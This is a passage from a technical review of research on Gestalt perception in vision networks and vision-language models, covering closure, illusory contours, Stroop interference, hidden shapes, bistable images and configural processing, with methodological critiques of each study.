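Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, measured closure from a network's embeddings, without retraining it. They used three kinds of image: a complete triangle, a triangle with only its corners left (aligned), and the same corners each turned on the spot so that they no longer pointed towards one another (disordered). The removed part of each side ranged from 50 to 95 percent. With s as cosine similarity,

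closure = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete)

A positive value means that the network represents the aligned corners as more like a triangle.

Aligned corners also share more pixels with a complete triangle than disordered ones do. To remove this advantage, Kim and colleagues always compared the fragments with a complete triangle in a different orientation and position. They averaged the measure over 768 sets of three images.

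Inception showed closure, and the effect grew as more of each side was visible, as it does in people. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Network | Closure |
|---|---|
| Inception, trained on ImageNet | Present |
| Same design, trained on random noise | None |
| Same design, trained on photographs with shuffled pixels | None |
| Same design, trained on photographs with shuffled labels | Weaker |
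| Same design, untrained | Weaker |
| Small convolutional network, three ImageNet categories | Present |
| Small fully connected network, same three categories | None |

Kim and colleagues conclude that closure results from learning to categorise natural images, with help from the convolutional design. Inception reached maximum closure after about a sixth of the training it needed for its best accuracy.

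The weaker effect in the untrained network is hard to interpret because the closure measure subtracts similarities without allowing for how widely they vary. In an invented example, a trained network gives similarities to the triangle of 0.60 for aligned corners and 0.50 for disordered ones, so its closure is 0.10. An untrained network that barely distinguishes any images gives 0.99 and 0.97, so its closure is only 0.02. But the untrained network places the disordered corners three times as far from the triangle as the aligned ones (0.03 against 0.01), while the trained network's distances are 0.50 and 0.40. An index like the one Jacob and colleagues use would be 0.11 for the trained network and 0.50 for the untrained one. A closure of zero after training on noise could also mean that the network gives all these figures nearly the same embedding.

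### Do the two findings conflict?

The titles of the two papers seem to contradict each other, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Baker and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Discs with a wedge cut out, fat or thin | Three corners of a line triangle |
| Network | AlexNet with a retrained output | Inception and smaller networks, not retrained for the test |
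| Measurement | Which pixels influence the answer | Whether fragments resemble a complete shape in the embedding |
| Result | The empty gaps have no influence | Aligned corners are closer to the triangle |

A network could easily produce both results, because it might represent three aligned corners as triangle-like without representing a line in the gap. Kim and colleagues initially called the claim that networks do not perceive illusory contours "too strong", arguing that a filled-in contour should appear in internal representations but not necessarily in a map of pixels. But they also expected their own network to fail the noise test.

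They later distinguished more sharply between illusory contours, which belong to a shape that seems to lie in front (modal completion), and their own triangles, which resemble a shape partly hidden behind something else (amodal completion). On this view, the two studies concern different phenomena. But Baker and colleagues cite evidence that people use the same process for both, so a network with only one kind of completion would still differ from people. Neither study included both tests on the same network, which would be the obvious next step.

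The abutting grating is a stricter kind of illusory contour, with no discs. Two sets of parallel lines meet with a slight offset, and people see a boundary where they meet. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022) points out that a standard edge detector finds nothing along that boundary. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) describes test images in which such boundaries outline handwritten digits, so the network has to name a shape that it cannot find from ordinary edges. The paper concludes that most current networks essentially lack this ability.

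Some networks with feedback connections do better on Kanizsa figures. Pang and colleagues gave a convolutional network feedback connections that predict the activity of earlier layers, and reported that the network perceived an illusory square. PredNet also responds to illusory contours, according to earlier work that Biscione and Bowers describe, but it did the opposite of people on every dot display. Finding one Gestalt effect in a network therefore does not reliably predict that it will show the others.

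### Kanizsa triangles in a masked autoencoder

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, examined how a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches (a masked autoencoder) represents Kanizsa triangles. They recorded each patch's activations from certain attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They reduced each patch's long list of activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most, and displayed these numbers as red, green and blue. In the resulting pictures, the inside of the illusory triangle has a different colour from the background when the discs line up, but the triangle is missing when they do not.

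The misaligned discs are a good control because only the arrangement of the elements changes. But Li and colleagues show only a few example pictures for this comparison, and do not report a score, how many figures they tested or how many heads behaved differently. A base-sized vision transformer has 144 heads, and some could separate the triangle from its background by chance. The evidence for grouping by continuity and proximity also consists of coloured examples, such as a dotted curve whose dots and gaps have similar colours.

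Li and colleagues took measurements on 1,495 photographs with marked objects. The main direction of variation separated objects from backgrounds, both in the transformer and in a convolutional network trained to fill in patches. In photographs, however, colour and texture also distinguish an object from its background, so this result is little evidence of how the networks respond to illusory triangles. The study's other scores come from the odd-one-out test that Wen and colleagues introduced. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not measure Gestalt laws directly, and they describe the link between the two as correlational.

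### Beyond similar responses to similar pixels

Two images can produce similar activations because they share pixels. Rotating or moving one of them rules out that explanation, but coarser similarities remain. In the test with triangles, for instance, the lines of aligned corners all lie along the sides of the triangle, whereas many disordered corners point outwards and cover a larger area. A unit that responds to how far the lines spread would therefore respond to aligned corners more as it does to the complete triangle than it would to disordered corners, and this difference would grow as the visible lines get longer. A better comparison would match the amount of line and its spread, and change only whether the fragments could join into a closed outline.

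The untrained version of the network should also score lower on a measure that allows for its narrower range of similarities. Researchers need to choose the layer or attention head on one set of figures and test it on another. The effect should also disappear under the conditions where it disappears in people. If added lines help a network even when they hinder people, the network is not grouping as people do. Biscione and colleagues call a test "severe" if it is likely to expose a false claim, and most of the evidence so far comes from less severe tests.

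### Changing only the distant parts

In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) met one of these requirements by keeping everything near the measured region the same. They hid part of a simple figure, had a masked autoencoder fill it in, and changed only distant elements.

In one display, Li and colleagues hid one dot in a mirror-symmetric pattern. When they moved its visible counterpart by up to 12 pixels, the dot the network drew moved with it. The drawn dot became fainter when they disrupted the symmetry of the surrounding dots. In another display, rotating five distant segments of a contour changed how the network filled in a missing segment, even though the two segments next to the gap stayed the same. The similarity of nearby pixels cannot explain these changes, but here too the researchers mainly show illustrative layouts.

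They measured the effects of training more systematically. They continued training one copy of a masked autoencoder on 100,000 photographs and another copy on jumbled versions that kept much of the local texture but disrupted the objects. Both copies then filled in the hidden gaps of 20 Kanizsa squares, whose sides were straight, curved inward or curved outward. The score below, F1, is high only if the network draws most of the expected contour and few edges elsewhere.

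| Further training | F1 (maximum 1) | Average distance from expected contour | Edge strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.516 | 4.1 pixels | 0.152 |
| Jumbled photographs | 0.263 | 6.3 pixels | 0.043 |

In a test with a cross, the hidden region could contain either a straight edge that continued the visible lines or a fourth arm that matched the opposite side. The original network and the copy trained on photographs favoured the arm. The copy trained on jumbled photographs favoured the straight edge. Its drawing had an average squared error of 0.007 when compared with the straight edge and 0.247 when compared with the arm. The close match to the straight edge suggests that this copy could still draw clean shapes, but followed nearby lines instead of the symmetry of the whole. Each kind of training was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

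Filling in a hidden region also differs somewhat from seeing an illusory contour. A person looking at a Kanizsa square can see that the gap is blank and still perceives an edge. The autoencoder receives no information about the gap and has to draw something there, which is closer to a person guessing what lies behind an obstacle.

### Shape cues without familiar objects

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether networks use Gestalt cues to separate a figure from its background. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of 25 vision transformers to decide which patches of a photograph belonged to the main object. They then applied these classifiers, without further training, to artificial shapes filled with random textures and colours. Each set of shapes isolated one cue.

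For many networks, the classifiers labelled surrounded regions as the figure almost perfectly, and for most they also favoured convex regions over concave ones. Classifiers trained on networks with random weights did much worse, as did rules based on a region's size or its distance from the centre. For stripes with parallel edges, some of those simple rules did about as well as the networks, so the stripe result is inconclusive. Symmetrical regions had no clear advantage.

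The absence of a symmetry effect does not contradict the experiment with mirrored dots, because a network can use symmetry to predict a missing element without using it to decide which region is the figure. As with any added classifier, the network may not use the information the classifier finds.

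## Do vision-language models see the whole figure or its parts?

Nobody appears to have published a test that directly asks the leading vision-language models of 2026 to name the large letter or the small ones. The closest evidence comes from colour words, shapes hidden in scenes, clinical vision tests, maze-like figures and ambiguous drawings. Models did badly on most of these, but several of the failures have explanations other than an inability to see the whole. The newest models in these studies date from around the start of 2026, and the results may not apply to models released since.

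### What changes when the answer comes in words?

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into a list of embeddings, roughly one for each patch of the picture. A small connecting network converts these embeddings into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer based on the converted embeddings and the prompt (the user's question or instruction).

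A wrong answer can therefore occur because the encoder doesn't represent the large shape, because the conversion loses it, or because the language model receives the information but fails to use it. The first explanation isn't always right, since the image encoder SigLIP recognised both animals in most of the object anagrams. Researchers can examine each part of an open model, but they can usually see only the written answers of a commercial one.

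A model may also answer correctly because it has memorized a famous figure. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models reported well-known illusions in fake versions that only resembled the originals. Web pages about psychology often describe a large H made of small Ss, so a test should also use new letter combinations and unfamiliar shapes.

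### Written words can override what the model sees

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The word slows them down and causes some errors. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) paired ten colour words with ten ink colours to make 100 images. The word and the ink conflicted in 90 of them.

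Teker and colleagues first tested two encoders, CLIP (2021) and SigLIP-2 (2025), by comparing each image's embedding with the embeddings of ten written descriptions. When the word and ink colour conflicted, CLIP matched the correct word 97.8 percent of the time but the correct ink only about 20 percent of the time. SigLIP-2 matched the word every time and the ink 5 to 6 percent of the time. When the letters were scrambled into nonwords, CLIP matched the ink about 78 percent of the time, so it had represented the colour in a usable form, but a readable word overrode it.

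The researchers then asked six open models, published between 2022 and 2024, what colour the word was. Kosmos-2 never reported the ink colour. InstructBLIP gave only the ink colour for 28.9 percent of the conflicting images, and LLaVA did so for 54.4 percent. BLIP-2 often mentioned both colours, and GIT gave a mixture of answers. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that the question is ambiguous, because "what color is the word" could also mean the colour the word names.

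The sixth model's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. This model, Qwen2-VL-7B, named the ink colour correctly on 31.1 percent of the conflicting images when the prompt told it to ignore the written word, and on 60.0 percent when a shorter prompt asked only for the ink colour. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. Across nine further prompts, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. With a range this wide, a low score on one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't see something.

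The study cites Navon, but the experiments among its stated contributions use colour words, not hierarchical letters. Its results also don't indicate whether a model would favour the large letter or the small ones that form it. A bias towards text favours a word over its ink colour, but it wouldn't favour either level of a hierarchical letter, since both are text.

### Could a model read the large letter without seeing it?

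Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to report which cells were filled in fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells. Between 10.7 and 41.8 percent of the cells in each grid were filled. Each grid was shown as two images, one with typed symbols (# for a filled cell and a dot for an empty one) and the other with solid squares on a blank background without gridlines.

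When the cells were drawn as typed symbols, Claude and ChatGPT had F1 scores of about 84 percent and Gemini had 63 percent. Both missed cells and false ones lower this score. With squares, all three scored between 29 and 39 percent. If a quarter of the cells were filled on average, calling every cell filled would have scored 40 percent, higher than any of the three models. Claude reported too few filled cells, ChatGPT reported far too many, and Gemini tended to report patterns that were not there.

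Levental concludes that the models locate things much better when they can treat them as text. This may be right, but the typed grids also have a dot in every empty cell, so a model can count cells along a row, while the other version leaves empty cells blank, with nothing to count. A small grey square in each blank cell would let the model count cells in the same way without using text.

Either explanation creates a problem for tests with hierarchical letters. Suppose a model copies out a large H made of small Ss row by row:

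```
S...S
S...S
SSSSS
S...S
S...S
```

A vision-language model shown a large H made of small Ss could transcribe the Ss and work out the large letter from the transcript, without representing the H as a single shape. A correct answer would show that the model can identify the large letter, but not that it does so as people do. Replacing the Ss with small blobs or fragments of outline would make transcription harder. Researchers could also compare the model's answers with those for a single letter of the same size, to check that it can recognise the large shape at all.

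### Shapes hidden in scenes

The objects in a scene can also be arranged to form a larger shape. For example, rooftops and trees might together outline an animal. Hemmat and colleagues introduced a benchmark of such images in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (NeurIPS 2024). Takatsuki and colleagues compare the images to pareidolia, such as seeing a face in a cloud, and count the benchmark among the tests that reduce the risk of memorisation.

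*Hidden in Plain Sight* tests whether a model can name a shape, which may not require seeing the whole shape. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out in *TopoPerception* that local curvature can be enough to tell a circle from a square, as it was for the networks that Baker and colleagues retrained.

*SemVink* (2025) introduced another set, HC-Bench, with 112 images that contain hidden text, objects or illusions. Leading vision-language models of the time identified the hidden content in at most 6 images (5.36 percent), even when prompted to look for it. When the researchers shrank the images, accuracy rose above 99 percent.

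Shrinking an image merges neighbouring pixels, which removes the rooftops and leaves the larger pattern of light and dark, much like the blur in the Global Advantage Stream of Rezvani and colleagues. The improvement shows that the models could recognise and describe the hidden shapes but had trouble detecting them among the details. People often get a similar effect by squinting at such pictures or stepping back from them. A model that can edit images could shrink them itself, but only if something prompted it to.

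Wizwand's *Character Recognition on IlluChar Semantic* (2026), a page on a website that collects benchmark scores, lists results for more recent models, all dated March 2026.

| | Large | Medium | Small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 4.6% | 12% | 5.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 3.6% | 6% | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
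| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 1.4% | 4% | 3.3% |

These scores are provisional evidence, because the page does not explain how the images were made or what the three sizes refer to. It also lists a "performance drop" for each model, ranging from 84 to 93 points. If the comparison is with ordinary characters, the models must have recognised about 88 to 98 percent of those, and hiding the characters caused nearly all the errors. Five of the six models did better with small characters than with large ones, which would fit the results from shrinking if the sizes are those of the hidden characters. The next step would be to shrink these images too and retest the same models.

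### Clinical tests of vision

Neurologists use simple visual tests to find out which abilities a patient has lost after a stroke. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes how Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave such tests to vision-language models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024.

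The researchers used 51 tests, 29 from clinical and research batteries and 22 built with the MindSet: Vision toolbox. Healthy adults' scores had already been published for 24 tests, and the researchers recruited 60 people online for the others. They sent each question to the model as a separate request. As in clinical practice, they counted a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a deficit. Of the 50 tests where this could be calculated, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16.

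| Level of vision | Examples | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparing the lengths of lines or the positions of gaps in circles | Substantially worse |
| Middle | Grouping fragments, finding embedded figures, separating overlapping shapes | Substantially worse |
| High | Naming objects, matching them across viewpoints | Slightly better |

The models' profiles were very similar to one another and unlike those of almost all patients. Storrs notes that people with selective visual problems usually have trouble with complex things such as faces. She suggests that captions on the web often name objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines, so the models had little chance to learn these comparisons.

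The type of question may account for part of the difference between levels, as Tangtartharakul and Storrs acknowledge. Many of the high-level tests ask for a name, while most of the others ask the model to compare shapes or choose a match. The number of deficits also depends on how much people's scores vary. On a test where nearly everyone scores close to 100 percent, a few mistakes are enough to put a model two standard deviations below the human average.

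### Which of the clinical tests concern parts and wholes?

The models failed most clearly at combining parts when one shape was partly hidden behind another. If a square covers part of a circle, people judge the picture to be more like one with a complete circle than one with a circle missing a piece. Over 30 trials with two options each, all three models chose the complete version less often than chance. They apparently matched the visible outline and did not fill in the hidden part.

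The models also scored below chance at matching a shape to its hidden contour, but this test had only five trials. Someone guessing among three options would get at most one right about 46 percent of the time, so any one model's result is weak evidence. The test that directly compares a changed relation between parts with a simple shift in position had only five or six trials, so it is no more reliable.

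Scores on the Frankenstein figures have to be interpreted differently, because a model got a point for naming the object correctly. Baker and Elder found that flipping half of the figure lowers people's accuracy but not that of networks, so a model that ignores arrangement could score higher than people and appear more capable. Tangtartharakul and Storrs grouped these figures with fragmented and rotated objects. Relative to people, the models did not perform significantly differently on this group than on ordinary object recognition. Comparing each model's accuracy on Frankenstein figures with its accuracy on the intact originals would measure its configural sensitivity.

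The models named separate letters and shapes about as well as people did, but much less accurately when the same items overlapped. The overlapping items are still whole and familiar, and the difficulty is deciding which lines belong together. This is better evidence of trouble with grouping than the tests with unfamiliar blobs, because the models can evidently name the items.

A problem with the prompts could have lowered some of the other scores. Eleven tests came from the Leuven Perceptual Organization Test, which covers varied abilities, including matching dot patterns and separating a figure from its background. The researchers list the same instruction for all eleven, saying that the target drawing is embedded in one of three other images. This is correct for the embedded-figure test but not for most of the others. If the models received the instruction as printed, they may have made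 some errors because they were trying to do the wrong task.

### Tracing a figure through the whole image

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count circles, squares, rows and columns, and the single-coloured paths between two points. The models made mistakes on these simple tasks. Following a path requires combining information over a long distance, but a model may still get the count right by using a few local clues or guessing a likely number.

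Zhou and colleagues tried to remove such clues by using topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. For example, whether a figure is in one piece or has a hole in it does not depend on the curvature or length of its lines. They make each image by randomly joining neighbouring points on a square grid until all the points are connected, without forming any closed loops. The result, called a spanning tree, looks like a maze of winding corridors, so most small patches contain the same few elements, such as straight stretches, turns and dead ends.

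The images belong to three topological classes. The model receives the same question every time, with five options labelled A to E, so the text contains no clue to the answer. Only B, C and D are ever correct. The easiest level uses 7 by 7 points, drawn on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels, and higher levels use more points. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on 300 images at the easiest level, 100 from each class, and published no accuracies for higher levels.

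Guessing among all five options would give 20 percent, and guessing among the three possible answers would give 33.3 percent.

| Model | Accuracy at the easiest level | Implied share of answers that were B, C or D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 22.00% | 66% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 19.67% | 59% |
| o3 (2025) | 12.00% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 30.00% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 24.33% | 73% |
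| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 33.33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 30.67% | 92% |

The last column is three times each model's accuracy, which estimates how often the model picked B, C or D, the only options that could be right. Zhou and colleagues found that each model chose its answers in nearly the same proportions whichever class it was shown. If the answers are unrelated to the images, a model that always picks B, C or D will be right a third of the time.

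This undermines Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. They based it on the finding that, within each company's models, the ones with stronger reasoning were less accurate. But if none of the models used the image, the differences in accuracy reflect only how often each model chose A or E, not how well it perceived the image. For example, o3 scored 12 percent because it strongly preferred A, which was never correct.

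None of the seven models appears to have used the images at all, which is still a striking result. The paper does not include scores from people, which would make the result easier to interpret. A person can see at a glance that two separate discs are two objects, but may have to trace a winding figure with a finger to tell whether it is in one piece. The paper also does not mention enlarging the images. If the models received pictures only 29 pixels wide, the size alone might have caused problems.

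Nor does topology rule out every local strategy. A spanning tree with 49 points always has 48 links. If there are no loops, each missing link adds one piece, so

number of pieces = number of points − number of links

A system could count short links all over the image and subtract, without following any path or representing the figure as a whole. It would still need information from the entire image, which is more than a circle-or-square test requires. But global perception is supposed to involve more than adding up local pieces.

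### Ducks, rabbits and other ambiguous animals

The duck-rabbit is a drawing in which the same shape can be a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. Psychologists call it bistable because people usually see one animal at a time, though they can switch between the two. The parts and their arrangement stay the same, so the change must be in how the viewer interprets them.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) used 29 bistable images, altered in 121 ways. According to Takatsuki and colleagues, the 12 models tested usually favoured one interpretation of an image. Rotating the image could change which interpretation they favoured, but most other alterations had little effect. Small changes in the prompt could have a large effect.

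Takatsuki and colleagues examined the process more closely in five versions of LLaVA, an open model, from 2023 and 2024: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, two versions of LLaVA-1.6, and Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B. They asked each one to list every animal in the picture, began its answer for it with "I see a", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. Because the duck-rabbit is famous, they also generated 50 new pictures with the visual anagram method of Geng and colleagues. A quarter-turn changes which animal each picture shows without rearranging its parts.

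Several cues changed the answers:

- Turning the original drawing by a few degrees was enough to make "rabbit" more likely than "duck".
- A red circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured the rabbit, and one near the beak favoured the duck. People look at similar places when they report each animal.
- Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the prompt made "rabbit" much more likely, and so did "It's Easter", though less strongly.

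The verbal hints affected which interpretation the model chose when the picture could support more than one. When the picture showed only an ordinary duck, the same hints almost never led the model to answer "rabbit", so it was not simply repeating the hints.

The new pictures are weaker evidence about rotation than about the other cues, because Takatsuki and colleagues analysed only those for which a model's answer reversed at some angle (between 37 and 44 of the 50).

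### Why does the model name only one animal?

The models rarely named both animals in an ambiguous picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers with more than one animal had a total probability of about 10 percent at the angle where both animals were equally likely, and less at other angles. The model could list two animals when a picture contained two, since such answers had a total probability of at least 98 percent for pictures with a duck and a rabbit side by side.

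When asked how many objects the ambiguous pictures contained, all five models answered "1" with a probability of at least 88 percent. For a different picture, in which a raven and a bear share a boundary, three models were less certain that there was one object, and they gave answers naming both animals a probability of 43 to 51 percent. The other two strongly favoured one object and named only one animal.

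Takatsuki and colleagues looked for the cause inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They replaced the embedding of one image patch at a time with the corresponding embedding from the picture of two animals. A few of these replacements had a large effect on both the count and the answer, making "2" more likely than "1" and making the model more likely to continue with "and" instead of ending the sentence. This is causal evidence that counting the objects and naming a single animal depend partly on the same information.

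Four other models (Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2-8B and InstructBLIP) behaved in broadly similar ways. Some models named both animals more often when given a hint that there were two, so naming one animal is a default rather than a fixed limit.

### Separate evidence for the duck and the rabbit

To find where the two interpretations came from, the researchers converted the embedding of each image patch directly into its highest-scoring words. Some patches gave "bird" and others, in different regions of the same drawing, gave "rabbit". Setting the embeddings of one group to zero reduced the probability of that animal's name almost to nothing. The image encoder had therefore supplied evidence for both animals, although the language model's answer usually included only one.

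Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between the two groups of patches, and the model's answer broadly followed that balance. Information from verbal hints instead moved to the end of the prompt in the middle layers of the language model, where it influenced the next word. Changes in how the text drew on the image patches explained only about 3 percent of the hints' effect. A hint therefore seems to bias the choice of words much more than it redirects the model to different parts of the picture.

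LLaVA's encoder had already mixed information from all the patches, so the fact that some patches support "duck" and others "rabbit" does not show that the model recognises the animals from separate parts. A patch on the beak may support "bird" only because the eye and the back of the head are in the right places. One could test this by keeping the beak unchanged, moving the eye or the rest of the head, and checking whether the beak patches still support "bird".

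## What inside a network, and what in its training, makes arrangement matter?

A network can use the arrangement of parts only if its design lets information from distant parts of an image interact. Whether it does so depends largely on what its training rewards. The best evidence about training comes from experiments in which researchers chose exactly what a network had to learn. To study the inside of a trained network, researchers either record activations and look for patterns, which gives correlational evidence, or change part of it and measure the effect, which gives causal evidence.

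### Why isn't a large receptive field enough?

Imagine a unit that receives input from all sixteen pieces of the wolf-and-elephant anagram, gives each piece a score for wolf-like brushstrokes and adds up the scores:

response = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆

The unit's receptive field covers the entire image, but it responds the same way to the wolf and the elephant because moving the pieces only changes the order of addition.

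If the unit gave each position its own weight, its response would change when the pieces moved. But each piece would still contribute independently, so the unit could not detect that an ear is next to a snout wherever the animal appears. The unit can detect such a relation only if the effect of one piece depends on another, and a threshold is enough to create this dependence. If an ear and a snout beside it each add 0.6 and the threshold is 1, the unit responds only to the two together. The large face templates in Tan and Poggio's model have a similar effect because they multiply the matches for different parts of a face.

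The scores in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* fit this account. ResNet-50's later units can receive input from the whole image, while BagNet-33's units cover at most 33 by 33 pixels. Yet ResNet-50 named both animals in only eight more of the 72 pairs than BagNet-33 did.

Scores also vary widely among vision transformers, although attention reaches the whole image from the first layer. Doshi and colleagues compared versions of ViT-B/16, all trained on category labels, that encode the positions of patches in different ways:

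| Position encoding | Both animals correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (standard) | 17 of 72 | 23.61% |
| Relative | 28 of 72 | 38.89% |
| Mixed rotary | 35 of 72 | 48.61% |
| Rotary | 37 of 72 | 51.38% |
| Rotary and absolute | 37 of 72 | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute | 38 of 72 | 52.77% |

Absolute encoding adds a learned list of numbers for each position, so the network has to work out from examples that one position is to the left of another. Relative encodings make that information available directly. Rotary encoding does so by rotating the numbers that represent each patch through an angle that depends on its position. If q and k are the lists that two patches at positions m and n contribute to an attention weight, and R is the rotation, then

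(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

The result depends on the displacement n − m, and not on where the two patches are in the image.

The gap between the standard version and the rotary ones is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the rotary versions could be. Doshi and colleagues conclude that encoding spatial relations is critical for this task. That is plausible, but the comparison isolates position encoding only if the versions were otherwise trained similarly, which the paper does not establish.

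### Letters that differ in shape, in arrangement or in both

Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, controlled which cues were available during training. They divided an image of 100 by 100 pixels into 25 cells and put handwritten letters in four of them. From these patterns they made three tasks, each with 24 classes:

- In the local task, every class has letters in the same four cells, but each class has its own set of letters.
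- In the configural task, every class contains L, R, N and M, but each class has its own arrangement.
- In the combined task, each class has both its own letters and its own arrangement.

The researchers trained seven convolutional networks, three feedforward and four recurrent. The networks first learned to name single letters, then learned one of the tasks from shifted, rotated or shrunken images.

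For the test, Jang and colleagues set aside four classes. The network received one example of each, plus a fifth image, the query. The query came from one of the four classes but was rotated by up to 270 degrees or shrunk to as little as 40 percent of its original size. The network's answer was the class whose example had the embedding closest to the query's, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Because the four classes were new to the network, it could not succeed by memorising what each class looked like when rotated.

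The networks learned to use either cue. With only four training classes, they did fairly badly on the configural task, but they quickly reached their best performance as the number of classes increased, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) described arrangement as more robust to rotation and scaling than letter shape. In the published version they describe the two as comparable, so the results for the separate tasks do not show that arrangement is the better cue.

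The local task was flawed because the letters always occupied the same cells, so a network could learn where a letter was as well as which letter it was. Networks trained on this task could tell arrangements apart to some extent, but this ability largely disappeared when Jang and colleagues shuffled the letters' positions during training and testing.

They also tested the networks on letters that had not appeared in the training patterns. Performance on the configural task hardly changed. Performance on the local task fell sharply but stayed above the level of guessing. (One of the nine supposedly new letters, L, had in fact been in the training set, though the new configural patterns used only A, C, E and F.)

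Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks process arrangement independently of local features, which is true in a limited sense. The classes in the configural task apparently differ in which cells are filled, so a network can tell them apart by treating each letter as a dark blob. That would explain why new letters made no difference. Because the patterns are shifted and rotated, the network can't rely on fixed positions and must represent the blobs' relative positions. But it can still ignore which letter is where, which is what distinguishes the two animals in an anagram.

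The task also does not show that the networks used the complete pattern, because the distance between two of the letters might be enough to distinguish four classes. Removing one letter at a time would be a simple check.

### Which cue did the networks prefer?

In the combined task, either cue is enough to identify the class, so the training does not force the network to use a particular one. Jang and colleagues then tested the trained networks on the local and configural tasks separately. The networks did much better when only the arrangement differed than when only the letters differed.

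The preference for arrangement could have come from the materials. Each letter had 500 handwritten versions, while the positions of the cells never varied, so arrangement was the more consistent cue. When Jang and colleagues moved the letters slightly within each pattern to address this, the networks relied on arrangement a little less but still used it effectively. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the low variability of the arrangements may still be part of the explanation. They also did not match the two cues for difficulty, whereas Kimchi and Amishav did so for their changes to faces.

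The training objective also affected the preference. In the main experiments, the networks learned to bring an image's embedding close to the average embedding of its class. When they learned to assign class labels instead, they relied more on arrangement. Recurrence made no clear difference. This agrees with another study by Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in which feedforward networks joined fragments into outlines (described in the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*). Jang and colleagues note that recurrence might still matter for harder changes, such as in viewpoint.

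In the same study, a vision transformer had a stronger preference for arrangement than ResNet-50 after both were trained on ImageNet and then on the combined task. This fits the idea that attention helps, but comparing one network of each kind isn't enough to establish it.

### Does the preference extend to faces?

For a more natural test, Jang and colleagues trained the networks to identify people in photographs, again with rotation and scaling, and then tested the networks on two sets of computer-generated faces. The faces in one set differed in features, such as the size of the eyes and mouth, and those in the other differed in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.

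The face-trained networks did better when the positions differed than when the features did. Networks trained on 350 ImageNet categories showed no such difference. If the position changes had simply been larger than the feature changes, the ImageNet networks should have done better on them too. However, the ImageNet networks did poorly on rotated faces, so their scores may have been too low to show a difference.

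Training networks to identify faces was not enough to produce the full effect. Networks trained only on upright, full-size faces were still biased towards arrangement when the test faces changed in size. When the test faces were rotated, these networks did poorly and showed no clear bias. Training on rotated faces therefore seems to matter for recognising the arrangement in a new orientation. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's general proposal that people process faces as wholes because this helps them recognise faces under varying conditions.

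### Learning to use arrangement and using it after ordinary training

The letter experiments show that convolutional networks can learn to recognise arrangements, and the networks that Hermann and colleagues trained on hierarchical letters also learned to do so. These experiments don't show that a network trained on photographs will use arrangement when its training doesn't require it. Arrangement is the only cue that works in the configural task, but fur or an eye is often enough to identify an animal in ImageNet, so a network can do well there without learning how the animal's parts fit together.

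Even the combined task differs from ordinary training, because it has isolated items on a plain background, two perfectly reliable cues, and rotations that the experimenters chose. In photographs, an animal's pose changes the arrangement of its parts while its fur stays much the same, so local features may be the more reliable cue. A network learns whichever cue is more useful in its training images, so networks trained on the letter task can prefer arrangement even if networks trained on photographs prefer local features.

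The face experiment is closer to spontaneous use of arrangement, since nobody designed the training photographs to separate features from spacing. But, as Strehle and colleagues argue, small differences in position are unusually useful for telling people apart.

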